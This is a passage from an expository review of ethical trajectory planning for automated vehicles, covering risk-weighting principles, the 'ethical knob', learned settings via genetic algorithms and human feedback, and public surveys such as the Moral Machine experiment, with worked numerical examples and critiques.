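- J_B is the average risk. Geisslinger and colleagues call minimising it the Bayes principle.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two road users, so it measures inequality.
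- J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ that brings it to a similar scale as the other terms. Leben's maximin rule compares chances of survival, whereas this term ignores how likely the harm is.
- J_R adds up each person's risk multiplied by r, his share of responsibility for it, which runs from 0 to just under 1.

(The 2022 paper prints J_B again in place of J_R, which is evidently a slip. The thesis has the correct version.)

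The responsibility term is easier to understand if we combine it with the first one. Since J_B is the sum of the risks divided by n, the two together come to

(w_B / n) · Σ (1 − r) · R

where R is each person's risk. Someone with a responsibility of 0.4 therefore counts for 60 per cent of a blameless person in the average. To assign responsibility, the planner works out the area that each road user can reach without breaking traffic rules. If a collision could happen only outside that area, he bears responsibility for it. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small share regardless of their behaviour, because their mass and speed are what make traffic deadly. The researchers concede that a car cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

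None of the weights favours passengers over third parties or the reverse. Geisslinger left out egoism and altruism because both require knowing who is in the car, which Rawls's veil of ignorance conceals. A user could adjust these weights to change the car's standard of fairness, but not to make it prioritise him. Such a control would be easier to reconcile with the European rule against prioritising occupants than an ethical knob that goes above 0.5.

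To justify using several principles at once, the thesis presents three invented choices between risks to two people. In each, one principle selects option A, although many people would find option B more sensible.

| Option A | Option B | Selects A | Selects B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0; the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Average risk | Equality, greatest harm |
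| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1; the other is safe | Equality | Average risk, greatest harm |
| Both are certain to be harmed, one by 0.6 and the other by 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Greatest harm | Average risk, equality |

### Two trajectories under two sets of weights

Suppose a car is driving between a cyclist on its right and an oncoming truck on its left. It can stay close to the cyclist (path A) or slow a little and move towards the truck (path B). The figures below are invented, γ is 8, and the truck driver's risk is small enough to ignore.

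| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| Inequality, J_E | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Greatest harm, J_M | 0.7⁸ = 0.058 | 0.6⁸ = 0.017 |
| Cost with weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 | **0.0419** | 0.0428 |
| Cost with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.0438 | **0.0407** |

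The car takes path A under the first set of weights and path B under the second. Path B has a slightly higher average risk, but it divides the risk more evenly and avoids the worst injury. With a weight of one third on each term, path B has the better score, 0.031 compared with 0.053 for path A, where lower is better.

If the cyclist has drifted out of his lane and has a responsibility of 0.4, the cost of path A under the second set of weights falls by 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.011, and that of path B by 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.005. The totals are 0.033 and 0.036, so the car chooses path A again and passes close to him.

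The equality term can lead the planner to endanger the safer of two people even though nobody gains. When that person's risk rises, the average risk rises by half as much, but the difference between the two risks shrinks by the full amount. The planner can therefore lower its risk cost this way whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 0.02 and the cyclist 0.05, another gives them 0.04 and 0.05, and the greatest harm is the same on both. With all three weights at one third, the average and equality terms add up to 0.022 for the first path and 0.018 for the second, so the planner picks the second path, which is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist.

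The same condition applies to the safest person in a larger group. Geisslinger and colleagues write that sharing the weight w_B between two terms keeps the planner from raising a responsible person's risk without any benefit. This is true of those two terms alone, but the equality term can still lead the planner to do so. To prevent this, a range of permitted weights would have to keep w_E at or below half of w_B.

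### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner, which weighted all the principles equally, with two others. A selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner did not consider risk. All three drove through 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways, some recorded in real traffic and some designed to be dangerous.

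Because nearly all the risks were close to zero, the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for every group compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own car to a similar risk as the selfish planner did, but its risk to third parties was clearly lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Their risk fell by more than the car's rose, but it was still higher than the car's because they suffer more harm in a collision.

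The simulated crashes only partly support this. Total harm to third parties was lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, but harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same. The researchers attribute the lack of difference to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. This still leaves a substantial gap in the evidence, because the planner reduced the risk that its own model predicted, and only the crashes tested whether that model was right.

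Because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. The 2,000 scenarios therefore provide no evidence about the term most likely to cause public argument. The risk model accounts for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not for errors in detecting them. Geisslinger also mentions that the predicted spread of positions extends beyond the edges of the road, where a vehicle is unlikely to be, which makes collisions on the road look less probable than they are.

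Speed is a smaller problem. On one core of a laptop, the prototype takes about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory, including 1.6 for risk and responsibility. A hundred trajectories would take 270 milliseconds, nearly three times the interval between plans. Ethical scoring accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the added time, and most of the rest is spent estimating collisions and harm. Parallel processing could bring planning within the interval, but the thesis reports no trial in a real car.

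### Who picks the principles and the weights?

The 2022 paper does not prescribe specific weights. It suggests that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different ones and calls user choice an important requirement, but it also says the values should come from a social consensus among all road users. These aims conflict when a user wants weights that the consensus rejects.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*) criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. They object that it takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios, according to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*). Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*) cite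 the same critique for a lack of transparency about how the designers chose the principles, how the planner resolves conflicts, and whether its decisions match what the law and society expect.

The worst-off term shows why context matters. Rawls was looking for principles for a whole society, while the planner applies his idea by comparing possible injuries in the next two seconds, regardless of their probability. Geisslinger agrees that the principles conflict and built the three choices in the table to show it. A weighted sum always produces an answer when they do, but the answer depends on the weights, so the objection shifts to where the weights come from.

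The thesis partly meets that demand. It lists ten principles from the literature and gives reasons for those it leaves out. It leaves out random choice, for example, because the car could then pass over the best trajectory it has found. It leaves out consent because the car cannot ask everyone affected ten times a second, though people could consent to the weights beforehand. Geisslinger admits that a literature search cannot guarantee a complete list.

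To find the weights, he ran an online survey in which 247 people each made nine choices between two distributions of risk. Each question gave only the collision probabilities and harms for two people, and participants answered as observers who were not at risk. In one example, option A gives the first person an 80 per cent chance of harm 0.6 and leaves the second safe. Option B gives the first a 70 per cent chance of harm 0.4 and the second a 20 per cent chance of harm 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so the choice shows whether someone cares more about equality, which favours B, or about avoiding the greatest harm, which favours A.

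The participants gave the most weight to average risk and seemed to care less about equality. This is a slight problem for the planner's design, because the equality term appeared to provide much of the protection for pedestrians and cyclists in the simulations. Geisslinger used the mean of the answers and says that this is a compromise, not a consensus, and that the sample was unrepresentative. The survey shows where the weights came from, which is part of what the critics wanted, but it doesn't show that a legislature or a court would accept them.

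Suryana and colleagues found that small changes in weights can abruptly change the chosen trajectory. In their simulation, a car is stuck behind a cyclist doing 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. They score four trajectories by how well each serves a policymaker who wants the law obeyed, a driver in a hurry and a cyclist who wants space. When the three are weighted equally, overtaking with a small gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest. Other weights favour a wide gap or staying behind, and when the top two trajectories have nearly equal scores, a slight adjustment can switch the choice.

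The planner also multiplies each trajectory's score by a "balance" factor that falls as the weights become more unequal. This is meant to keep anyone's interests from being ignored, but the factor is the same for every trajectory, so it cannot change which one the car chooses. If anyone's weight is zero, every score becomes zero and the car has no basis for choosing. A minimum weight for each person would be a better safeguard against extreme user settings.

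### Egoistic, altruistic and collective driving

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested a simpler control, a three-position selector. For every possible collision, their planner estimates one risk from the car's perspective and another from the other road user's. The egoistic position minimises the first risk, the altruistic position the second, and the collective position their average. These positions correspond to x = 1, x = 0 and x = 0.5 on the ethical knob.

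The two risks can differ because one party would suffer more in the crash, or because one is less certain about what the other will do. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its sensors may show a comfortable gap, but the other driver could not have seen it coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for ignoring both differences. They are right about uncertainty but wrong about severity, since the Munich harm model calculates harm separately for each party, based on the parties' masses and whether each is enclosed in a vehicle.

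The test used 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging lanes and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. The planner ran each scenario once in the egoistic position and three times in each of the other positions, varying how uncertain other road users were assumed to be about the car's movements. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped to let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could easily predict its movements, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

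Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk cost by 7 to 9 per cent and lowered that of each other road user by 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the assumed uncertainty. These are percentages of different amounts, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net change. However, total risk was equal or lower under the collective setting in every comparison.

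The altruistic position produced the highest total risk. It put far more risk on the car, and across the three groups of scenarios it did not consistently make others much safer than the collective position did. A planner that gives its own passenger no weight will accept any danger to that passenger to reduce the risk to others even slightly. Suppose one path has a risk of 10 for the car and 20 for others, and another has 30 and 19. The altruistic car takes the second path, which lowers the risk to others by 1 but raises the total from 30 to 49.

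An egoistic planner can make the opposite mistake, so this alone doesn't explain why altruism performed worse. The equations suggest another reason. When the planner calculates the risk from another driver's perspective, it includes that driver's uncertainty about the car but treats its own best guess of the driver's position as exact. At the altruistic setting, the car therefore makes no allowance for being wrong about where others will go. The results at T-junctions fit this explanation. The altruistic car travelled less far than the egoistic one, 46 to 51 metres on average against 52, yet it came closer to the nearest vehicle, at 3.6 to 4.0 metres against 4.1.

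As in the Munich test, the other vehicles did not react, so a car that waited in an awkward place got no help, though real drivers might have made room for it. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. They used the prediction network from Munich, which they found often gave physically impossible predictions and was overconfident about the first moments. They replaced such predictions with an assumption of constant speed and turning rate. These problems with the network are a reason to be careful with the Munich results too.

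### An ethical knob inside the planner

Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches in a planner for connected and automated vehicles. An ethical knob sets how heavily the planner weighs risks to the car relative to risks to other road users, and a second set of weights balances four principles: utilitarianism, justice, deontology and responsibility. They intend the knob mainly for adapting cars to different regions. In simulations of several traffic scenarios, neutral knob settings gave the lowest overall risk cost.

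A simple model shows why we should expect this, and how much a departure from neutral costs. Suppose the car between the cyclist and the truck has one metre of sideways room, and d is how far it moves away from the cyclist. Let the passenger's risk be d² and the cyclist's (1 − d)², in arbitrary units. With a passenger weight of x, the planner minimises

x · d² + (1 − x) · (1 − d)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = 1 − x. At x = 0.5 the car drives in the middle, and at x = 0.6 it moves 10 centimetres towards the cyclist. The total risk, (1 − x)² + x², is 0.50 at the neutral setting, 0.52 at x = 0.6 and 0.82 at x = 0.9. A mild preference for the passenger therefore raises the total by 4 per cent and a strong one by 64 per cent.

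When many trajectories are available, adjusting the ethical setting can therefore change the car's behaviour gradually, whereas in the two-option cases it had no effect until the setting reached the switching point. Choices such as whether to overtake still have no intermediate option, so the car's behaviour changes abruptly, as it did in the work of Suryana and colleagues.

The neutral setting gives the lowest total risk in this model almost by definition. At x = 0.5, the cost is half the total risk, so minimising one also minimises the other. The same is true of the collective position in the test by Tolksdorf and colleagues. In a real planner, comfort, travel time and constant replanning can change this result, so the simulations are a useful check that the software works as intended. They cannot show that neutral is the right setting, because that depends on whether the user ought to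 minimise total risk.

The second set of weights in the planner by Liu and colleagues changes as the car drives. It combines people's pairwise judgements of which principles matter more with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This coefficient gives more weight to whatever varies most in relative terms, which may have little to do with moral importance. Risks of 0.0001 and 0.0003 on two trajectories have a coefficient of 0.5, while risks of 0.10 and 0.12 have one of 0.09, so the coefficient on its own would favour the principle with much smaller risks. Changing weights also make a personal setting harder to understand, since the same knob position can lead to different trade-offs on different streets.

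## Learning the setting from experience and feedback

In the planners described so far, people choose the ethical weights, or at least the formula that produces them. A car can also learn its setting from simulated crashes or from people who judge its decisions. Engineers then don't have to foresee every situation, but the user's choice may have much less effect.

### A knob that sets itself

In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) developed a method for a car to learn where to set its own knob. The team, which included two of the knob's three inventors, wanted a compromise between passengers' moral preferences and society's values, and had simulated cars learn it from collisions.

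A neural network sets the knob. It takes into account how many pedestrians are present, who the passengers are, how badly a crash might hurt each group, and which moral attitude the passenger has selected. This list comes from *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, a student's notes on a lecture by Andrea Loreggia, one of the paper's authors. Engineers usually train a network by correcting its wrong answers, which requires knowing the right ones. A genetic algorithm needs only a score for each network:

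1. Create a population of networks with random internal weights. Each stands for one car, and at first they all behave randomly.
2. Run them through simulated crashes and score what they do.
3. Keep the networks with the best scores, and combine and slightly alter their weights to produce the next generation.
4. Repeat until the scores stop improving.

The score depends partly on how a car's choice compares with what the average car in the population would do. A car that steers when the average car would hold its course is rewarded for reducing the danger more than others would, and a car that holds its course when the average car would steer is punished.

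Suppose the reward and the punishment are both r, and a car that behaves like the average gets neither. When the others hold course, steering earns r and holding course earns nothing. When the others steer, steering earns nothing and holding course loses r. Steering is therefore better by r whatever the other cars do, and only the harm to the passenger, or the passenger's stated attitude, can lead a network to hold course. A programmer chooses r, which largely determines the knob's final setting. In a separate simulation by Contissa and colleagues, the population became egoistic or altruistic depending on how heavily the programmers penalized individual choices.

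The reward also treats steering as considerate. This is true when a lone passenger faces several pedestrians, but in the earlier example with four passengers and two third parties, steering raised the expected death toll. A car that steered there would still earn the reward, unless another part of the score corrected for it. Engineers still specify the right response beforehand through the reward, as Roff said they would have to.

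### From the passenger's attitude to the car's assessment

In this version, the knob's position represents the car's estimate of how much the passengers' lives should count relative to those of third parties in a particular scene, rather than the user's decision. The user's attitude is one of several inputs, and its influence depends on the weights that the genetic algorithm happened to find.

The user's attitude could have little influence. In a simple invented example, a network sets the passenger weight on a certain street to x = 0.3 + 0.2a, where a is the user's attitude, from 0 for a complete altruist to 1 for a complete egoist. The altruist gets a weight of 0.3 and the egoist gets 0.5, which is impartial. In the knob's first worked example, where the switching point is 0.64, both cars steer, so the egoist's choice makes no difference, and he would not know that unless the car told him.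 On another street, the same attitude might matter much more.

In return, the setting can vary with circumstances, unlike a fixed number. A user might accept more danger to himself for a group of pedestrians than their number alone would justify, or less when he has passengers. But if the car puts the learned weight into the original formula, it may count the same fact twice. Suppose steering gives one passenger a 0.9 risk of dying, and holding course gives each of two pedestrians a 0.4 risk. At x = 0.5, the weighted risks are 0.45 for steering and 0.40 for holding course, so the car holds course. If a network lowers x to 0.4 because there are two pedestrians, the weighted risks become 0.36 and 0.48, and the car steers. The formula had already multiplied the pedestrians' risk by two, so the adjustment counts their number again and raises the expected deaths from 0.8 to 0.9.

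The network produces a number that other software can check. If the law caps the passenger weight at 0.5, the planner can replace any higher value with 0.5 before using it. The inputs need checking too, because a network given data about the passengers might learn to favour some of them by age, which the German and European rules forbid.

### Learning from people's comparisons

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice and colleagues do without the knob and train software to choose the action directly. The software takes over from the ordinary driving system only when braking cannot prevent a collision. It then holds course, swerves left or swerves right.

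They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that AI companies also use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the agent learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If two decisions have scores R_A and R_B, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

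A one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance, and a three-point lead means 95 per cent. In this experiment, the learned score made up 70 per cent of the agent's reward, and fixed safety rules made up the rest.

The team wrote 200 crash scenarios and kept 40 of them for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction, and ends after a single decision. A codebook of written rules supplies the correct answers. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians, which is to swerve left in 100 scenarios, hold course in 60 and swerve right in 40. The Kantian answer is to hold course in all 200. The two raters came from a college population and had no formal background in either theory. They picked the decision they found more ethical, without using the codebook.

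After two million training steps, the utilitarian agent gave the codebook's answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). Choosing at random would get about 13 right, and always swerving left would be right in half of the full set. When the researchers removed the human feedback and rewarded the agent directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second is the highest point on a training curve and does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 40, but the gap is probably too large for this to explain.

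### Did the raters teach the car omission bias?

Mbrice and colleagues think the agent accurately learned what the raters liked. They report that in about half of the scenarios it sacrificed itself instead of minimising casualties, and that the raters had responded well to such decisions. They connect this with omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. The psychologists Ritov and Baron studied this bias in 1990 in people reluctant to vaccinate. On this reading, the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to steering the car into somebody else, and the agent learned a penalty for steering that nobody had explicitly specified.

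This may be right, but several details suggest that the reward model failed. With human feedback, the agent swerved right but never left, although left was the correct answer in half of the scenarios. A reluctance to steer into people would not explain this difference unless the self-sacrificing option was usually on the right. During training, the reward model's score levelled off while the agent's performance by the codebook kept falling. The paper attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the model had fitted accidental features of the raters' answers, yet it also says that the self-sacrifice did not result from model failure.

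The scoring is also puzzling. If the codebook counts only pedestrians, a swerve that kills only the passenger should count as correct, so a tendency toward self-sacrifice should not have lowered the agent's accuracy much.

The Kantian agent learned to hold its course every time, but this does not show that it learned Kantian reasoning. The correct answer never changes, so software that ignored the scene would also score 100 per cent. The researchers present the result only as a check that their training process was stable. It is a weak check, because the process might handle a constant answer and still fail when the answer depends on the scene. The run without human feedback shows that the agent can learn answers that depend on the scene, but that run bypasses the reward model.

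A better check would replace the raters with a program that always prefers the codebook's answer and leave everything else unchanged. If accuracy rose to about 90 per cent, the raters' preferences probably caused the original result. If it stayed near 42.5 per cent, the problem would be the reward model or how the researchers trained it.

Even a clear result would describe only these two raters, because a sample of two is too small to distinguish a general human tendency from one person's habits. The researchers acknowledge this in their limitations, but they go further in their abstract, where they suggest that the method learns ethics as people practice it.

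Researchers could test raters for omission bias by showing each one a scene in which holding course kills two people and steering kills one, then the same scene with the deaths swapped. A rater who counts only deaths will choose to steer in the first version and hold course in the second. One who holds course both times needs more than two lives at risk ahead to justify killing one person by steering. Repeating the test with three, four and five people ahead would show roughly how large that rater's steering penalty is.

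Calling this a bias assumes that acting and failing to act are morally equal, which many philosophers deny. If most people also reject that assumption after thinking about it, a car that learns from them has learned a real moral preference. However, nobody decided to give the car that preference. An engineer who writes a steering penalty into a cost function can defend its size or change it, but one who collects comparisons may not know the penalty exists.

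### Learning to drive within a risk limit

Learning can also affect how a car drives long before a crash. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) used a toy motorway on which badly injured cats sometimes lay in the car's path. The ordinary driving reward did not depend on the cats, but the car learned to avoid them when an ethical signal was added. During training, it earned about the same ordinary reward and had about as many collisions as a car trained without the signal.

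Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, use recorded traffic from six American cities. The details and figures here come from an earlier version, *Learning to Drive Ethically*. Their agent chooses a target speed, a sideways position and how long to take to reach them, up to two seconds. Conventional software then plans a smooth path and follows it.

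The agent earns rewards for keeping up its speed, making progress and arriving. It loses 15 points for leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 10 for hitting another vehicle. Ethical risk is a separate cost, calculated with the Munich group's harm model. This cost gives equal weight to average risk, inequality and the greatest possible harm, but leaves out responsibility. For comparison, Li and Okhrin also trained a selfish version, whose cost includes only the risk to its own car, and a standard version with no risk cost.

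The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost D at or below a limit η. During training, the agent maximises

J − λ · (D − η)

where J is the expected reward and λ is the price of risk. Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lets it fall when the cost is below. In an invented example, overtaking a cyclist earns 3 extra points of reward and adds 0.2 to the cost. At λ = 10 the added risk costs 2 points, so overtaking pays. At λ = 20 it costs 4, and the car stays behind. The designers choose the limit, and the training finds the price.

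This limit is looser than the hard constraint in the Munich planner because it applies to the average cost across drives, while the Munich constraint applies to every plan. If nine drives have a cost of 0.2 each and the tenth has a cost of 4.2, the average is 0.6, so a limit of 0.6 allows all ten, even though the nine low-cost drives do nothing to protect a cyclist on the tenth.

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, and an agent trained only on ordinary moments would learn little about them. The agent therefore trains most often on past experiences in which the reward or cost differed sharply from its prediction. The researchers also gave the agent a memory of the preceding moments so it could learn where other vehicles were likely to go.

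They trained the agents on 1,300 scenarios and tested them on 75 new ones. The table gives the average risks.

| Version | Limit η | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

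At every limit, the ethical version put less risk on others than the selfish version. But the selfish version also greatly reduced that risk, because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids many that would hurt others. At the limit of 0.6, it achieved about nine-tenths of the ethical version's reduction. In these scenarios, including any risk cost mattered much more than whose risk it covered. However, the scenarios are mostly ordinary traffic, and careful driving cannot protect both a passenger and a pedestrian when the car must choose between them.

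At the two lower limits, the ethical version was also safer for its own passengers than the selfish one. Li and Okhrin conclude that consideration for others benefits the car too, which is plausible in traffic, but the comparison doesn't establish it. A selfish car could in principle have driven exactly as the ethical one did, with the same low risk, so it evidently didn't learn a better way of driving that was available to it. One likely reason is that a selfish car has no incentive to reduce risk further once its cost is below the limit. The ethical cost includes other people's risk, which is usually higher, so the same limit probably requires more caution. Chance in training may also matter, since the selfish car was safest for itself under the loosest limit.

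On a two-way road with congestion in the opposite lane, the standard car overtook a cyclist with an uncomfortably small gap, while the ethical car stayed behind. When another vehicle turned right into the road ahead, the ethical car let it in despite having right of way, and the standard car collided with it. Nobody wrote a rule for either situation. A learned policy can apply one cost to hundreds of scenes like these, which would be hard to do with written rules.

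Cars with the same cost function can still behave differently, depending on how they are trained. The researchers also trained one version without the memory and another without the extra practice on surprising experiences. In five of the six comparisons between ethical and selfish training across the three limits, the ethical car put more risk on others than the selfish car did. Li and Okhrin attribute such reversals to ineffective training. A buyer who chose the "ethical" setting could therefore get a car that was more dangerous to other people, even though its cost function matched his choice.

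### Changing and inspecting a learned setting

If users can change a learned setting between trips, the car's training must cover the settings they can choose. Li and Okhrin trained a separate agent for each combination of cost and limit, so a car with their two modes and three limits would need six agents, each with its own safety tests. Iacca and colleagues need only one network because they make the user's attitude an input to it. However, the network will respond reliably only to combinations of attitude and scene that resemble those in its training, which may not include an extreme altruist with three children on board.

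A learned setting is also harder to inspect. An investigator can read x = 0.6 from a cost function, but a trained network may contain thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to the passenger. She can still estimate the setting from the car's behaviour. In a simulation where steering gives the passenger a 50 per cent risk of dying, she gradually raises the pedestrian's risk of dying if the car holds course, until the car steers. If it begins to steer at 75 per cent, it is behaving as if x were 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. Under a cap of 0.5, it should have steered by the time the two risks were equal.

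A learned setting may change from one scene to the next, so a tester has to repeat the test at other speeds, with more people and in other places. She cannot test every scene, because even if each of the 40 numbers that describe a scene in *The Ethical Decision Head* could take only two values, there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations. The test can reveal a setting that breaks the law, but passing it does not prove that the car always obeys the law.

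If users can choose the setting, it seems better to let the car learn to predict movements and injuries but keep the weight between people explicit. The user could then change the weight, a legislature could cap it and an investigator could read it. Such a car would be less sensitive to context than one with a learned knob, and errors in its predictions could still defeat the user's choice. Someone would also have to supply the default weight. Researchers can fit one to the survey choices of thousands of people, a much broader basis than the comparisons of two raters.

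## What people say they want

A survey could supply the default weight for a car's planner, but people answer differently when judging a car than when thinking of buying one. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found this in six online surveys of Americans, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, formally published in 2016).

### Approving of one car and buying another

Each participant earned 25 cents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most questions were about a car that could save pedestrians by killing its passenger.

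| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative, or one that would protect you both? | Medians of 19 and 50 out of 100 |
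| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others, 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such a sacrifice by a car to save ten people? | Average agreement probably between 33 and 46 out of 100 |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car if the government requires it to minimise deaths, or if it does not? | Medians of 21 and 59 out of 100 |

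Most participants thought the self-sacrificing car was moral and were comfortable with other people having it, but they were much less willing to buy one themselves. Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma, because each buyer is tempted to choose a car that protects its own passengers while hoping that others will not.

The drop from 50 to 19 in the third survey is more informative than either number alone because the same people rated both cars. The individual ratings are a poor forecast of sales, since even the protective car only reached the middle of the scale and few participants can have had any experience of driverless cars. Participants had also just pictured themselves and a relative dying, which probably made the crash rule seem more important than it would in a showroom. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects opinion at the start of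 a public debate and may not last.

The moral answers roughly translate into a position x on the ethical knob. If steering would certainly kill one passenger and holding course would certainly kill n pedestrians, the car steers when x < n / (n + 1). Approval of the sacrifice was low when it saved one pedestrian and strong when it saved five or more. Someone who refuses it for one and accepts it for five has an x between 0.5 and 0.83. This range is wide, and a steering penalty could produce the same answers without any preference for the passenger.

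### Saving more lives or staying on course

People behave similarly when they drive themselves in a simulation. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues had 189 people drive in virtual reality and choose between two lanes. When one person stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other, no more than 12 of the 189 drove into the larger group.

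In another test, participants could spare a group of two to seven people only by driving off a cliff. About half did so even for the smallest groups, and in the best-fitting model the switch to self-sacrifice came between four and five people. That corresponds to an x between 0.80 and 0.83 on the knob, though the half who drove off the cliff for two people must have had an x below 0.67. These choices resemble what Bonnefon's participants called moral more than what Bonnefon's participants said they would buy, but a virtual death does the driver no harm. Some participants also thought the car was too slow to kill anyone, so hitting the group may have looked like the safest way to stop.

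The best-known survey, *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), collected nearly 40 million answers from volunteers around the world through a website. Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), describes the design. Each participant saw 13 crashes and chose between two possible outcomes for each. The crashes varied in nine respects, including how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve to save people.

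The three strongest preferences worldwide were for saving more lives, saving humans over animals, and saving the young over the old. Staying on course was not among them, although Kuhn, Reit and colleagues (2024) note in *Let the Driver off the Hook?* that Western countries preferred inaction more than others did. A car that followed the average answer would therefore have a small steering penalty at most. However, the volunteers were not a representative sample, and they had to pick one of the two outcomes. In the study whose figures Hölzer checked, most people apparently chose equal treatment when that was an option.

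Moral Machine participants also knew exactly who would die. In 2019, Björn Meder and colleagues instead studied choices under risk and uncertainty, and found a preference for defaults, such as staying in the lane. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) summarises their first experiment, of 872 people. On one question, the share who answered "never swerve" was consistently higher when the car was autonomous. Since the outcome of a real crash is never certain in advance, this preference may be a better guide to what people would accept than the Moral Machine results. The ethical knob cannot express it, because no value of x makes a car stay on course in every case.

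### When the crash rule competes with safety and price

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, ran a discrete choice experiment with 1,032 Koreans. Participants chose between hypothetical cars, comparing several features at once as car buyers normally do, and the researchers used their choices to infer how much each feature mattered. The cars differed in whether they protected the driver or the pedestrian, who was responsible for an accident, the yearly probability of an accident, the personalisation of the algorithm, and the price.

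Whether a car protected the driver or the pedestrian had no significant effect on its appeal. A lower accident probability made a car substantially more attractive, as did holding the manufacturer or software developer responsible for accidents instead of the driver.

This looks very different from the purchase gap in the American surveys, but both results may be right. Suppose a passenger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash each year, and one such crash in a thousand involves a choice between him and a pedestrian. The crash rule then affects his survival in one year out of 10 million. A car that is 10 per cent safer overall saves him in one year out of 100,000, a hundred times as often. A buyer who compares the two features has good reason to care more about general safety, even if he would refuse a self-sacrificing car when asked only about the crash rule.

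An average effect near zero can also hide disagreement. If half the buyers want a car that protects the driver and half want one that protects pedestrians, their preferences cancel out in the average even though everyone cares. Kim and colleagues used a mixed logit model, which lets the importance of each feature vary from person to person. They found that men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. So a personal setting might still matter a lot to some buyers.

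Attitudes may also differ between countries. For *Trust in Moral Machines*, Teychenié, Cloarec and Meyer-Waarden (2026) surveyed 300 people each in the United States, Mexico and China about how much they trusted a car's performance. Each person read one of eight descriptions, which combined partial or full automation, a self-protective or utilitarian crash rule, and mild or severe accidents. In the United States and Mexico, the utilitarian rule increased the advantage in trust that full automation had over partial automation when accidents were severe. In China it did so only when accidents were mild, and it undermined trust when they were severe. But only 37 or 38 people in each country read each description, so researchers should repeat the experiment before manufacturers design cars around such a complex pattern.

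### Weights fitted to public choices

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, turned people's choices into a formula that a planner could use. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, 78 per cent of them students, and kept the data from 87. Each participant made 24 choices between two actions a car could take, which were described in writing by six features. Participants could also choose for the car to take no action.

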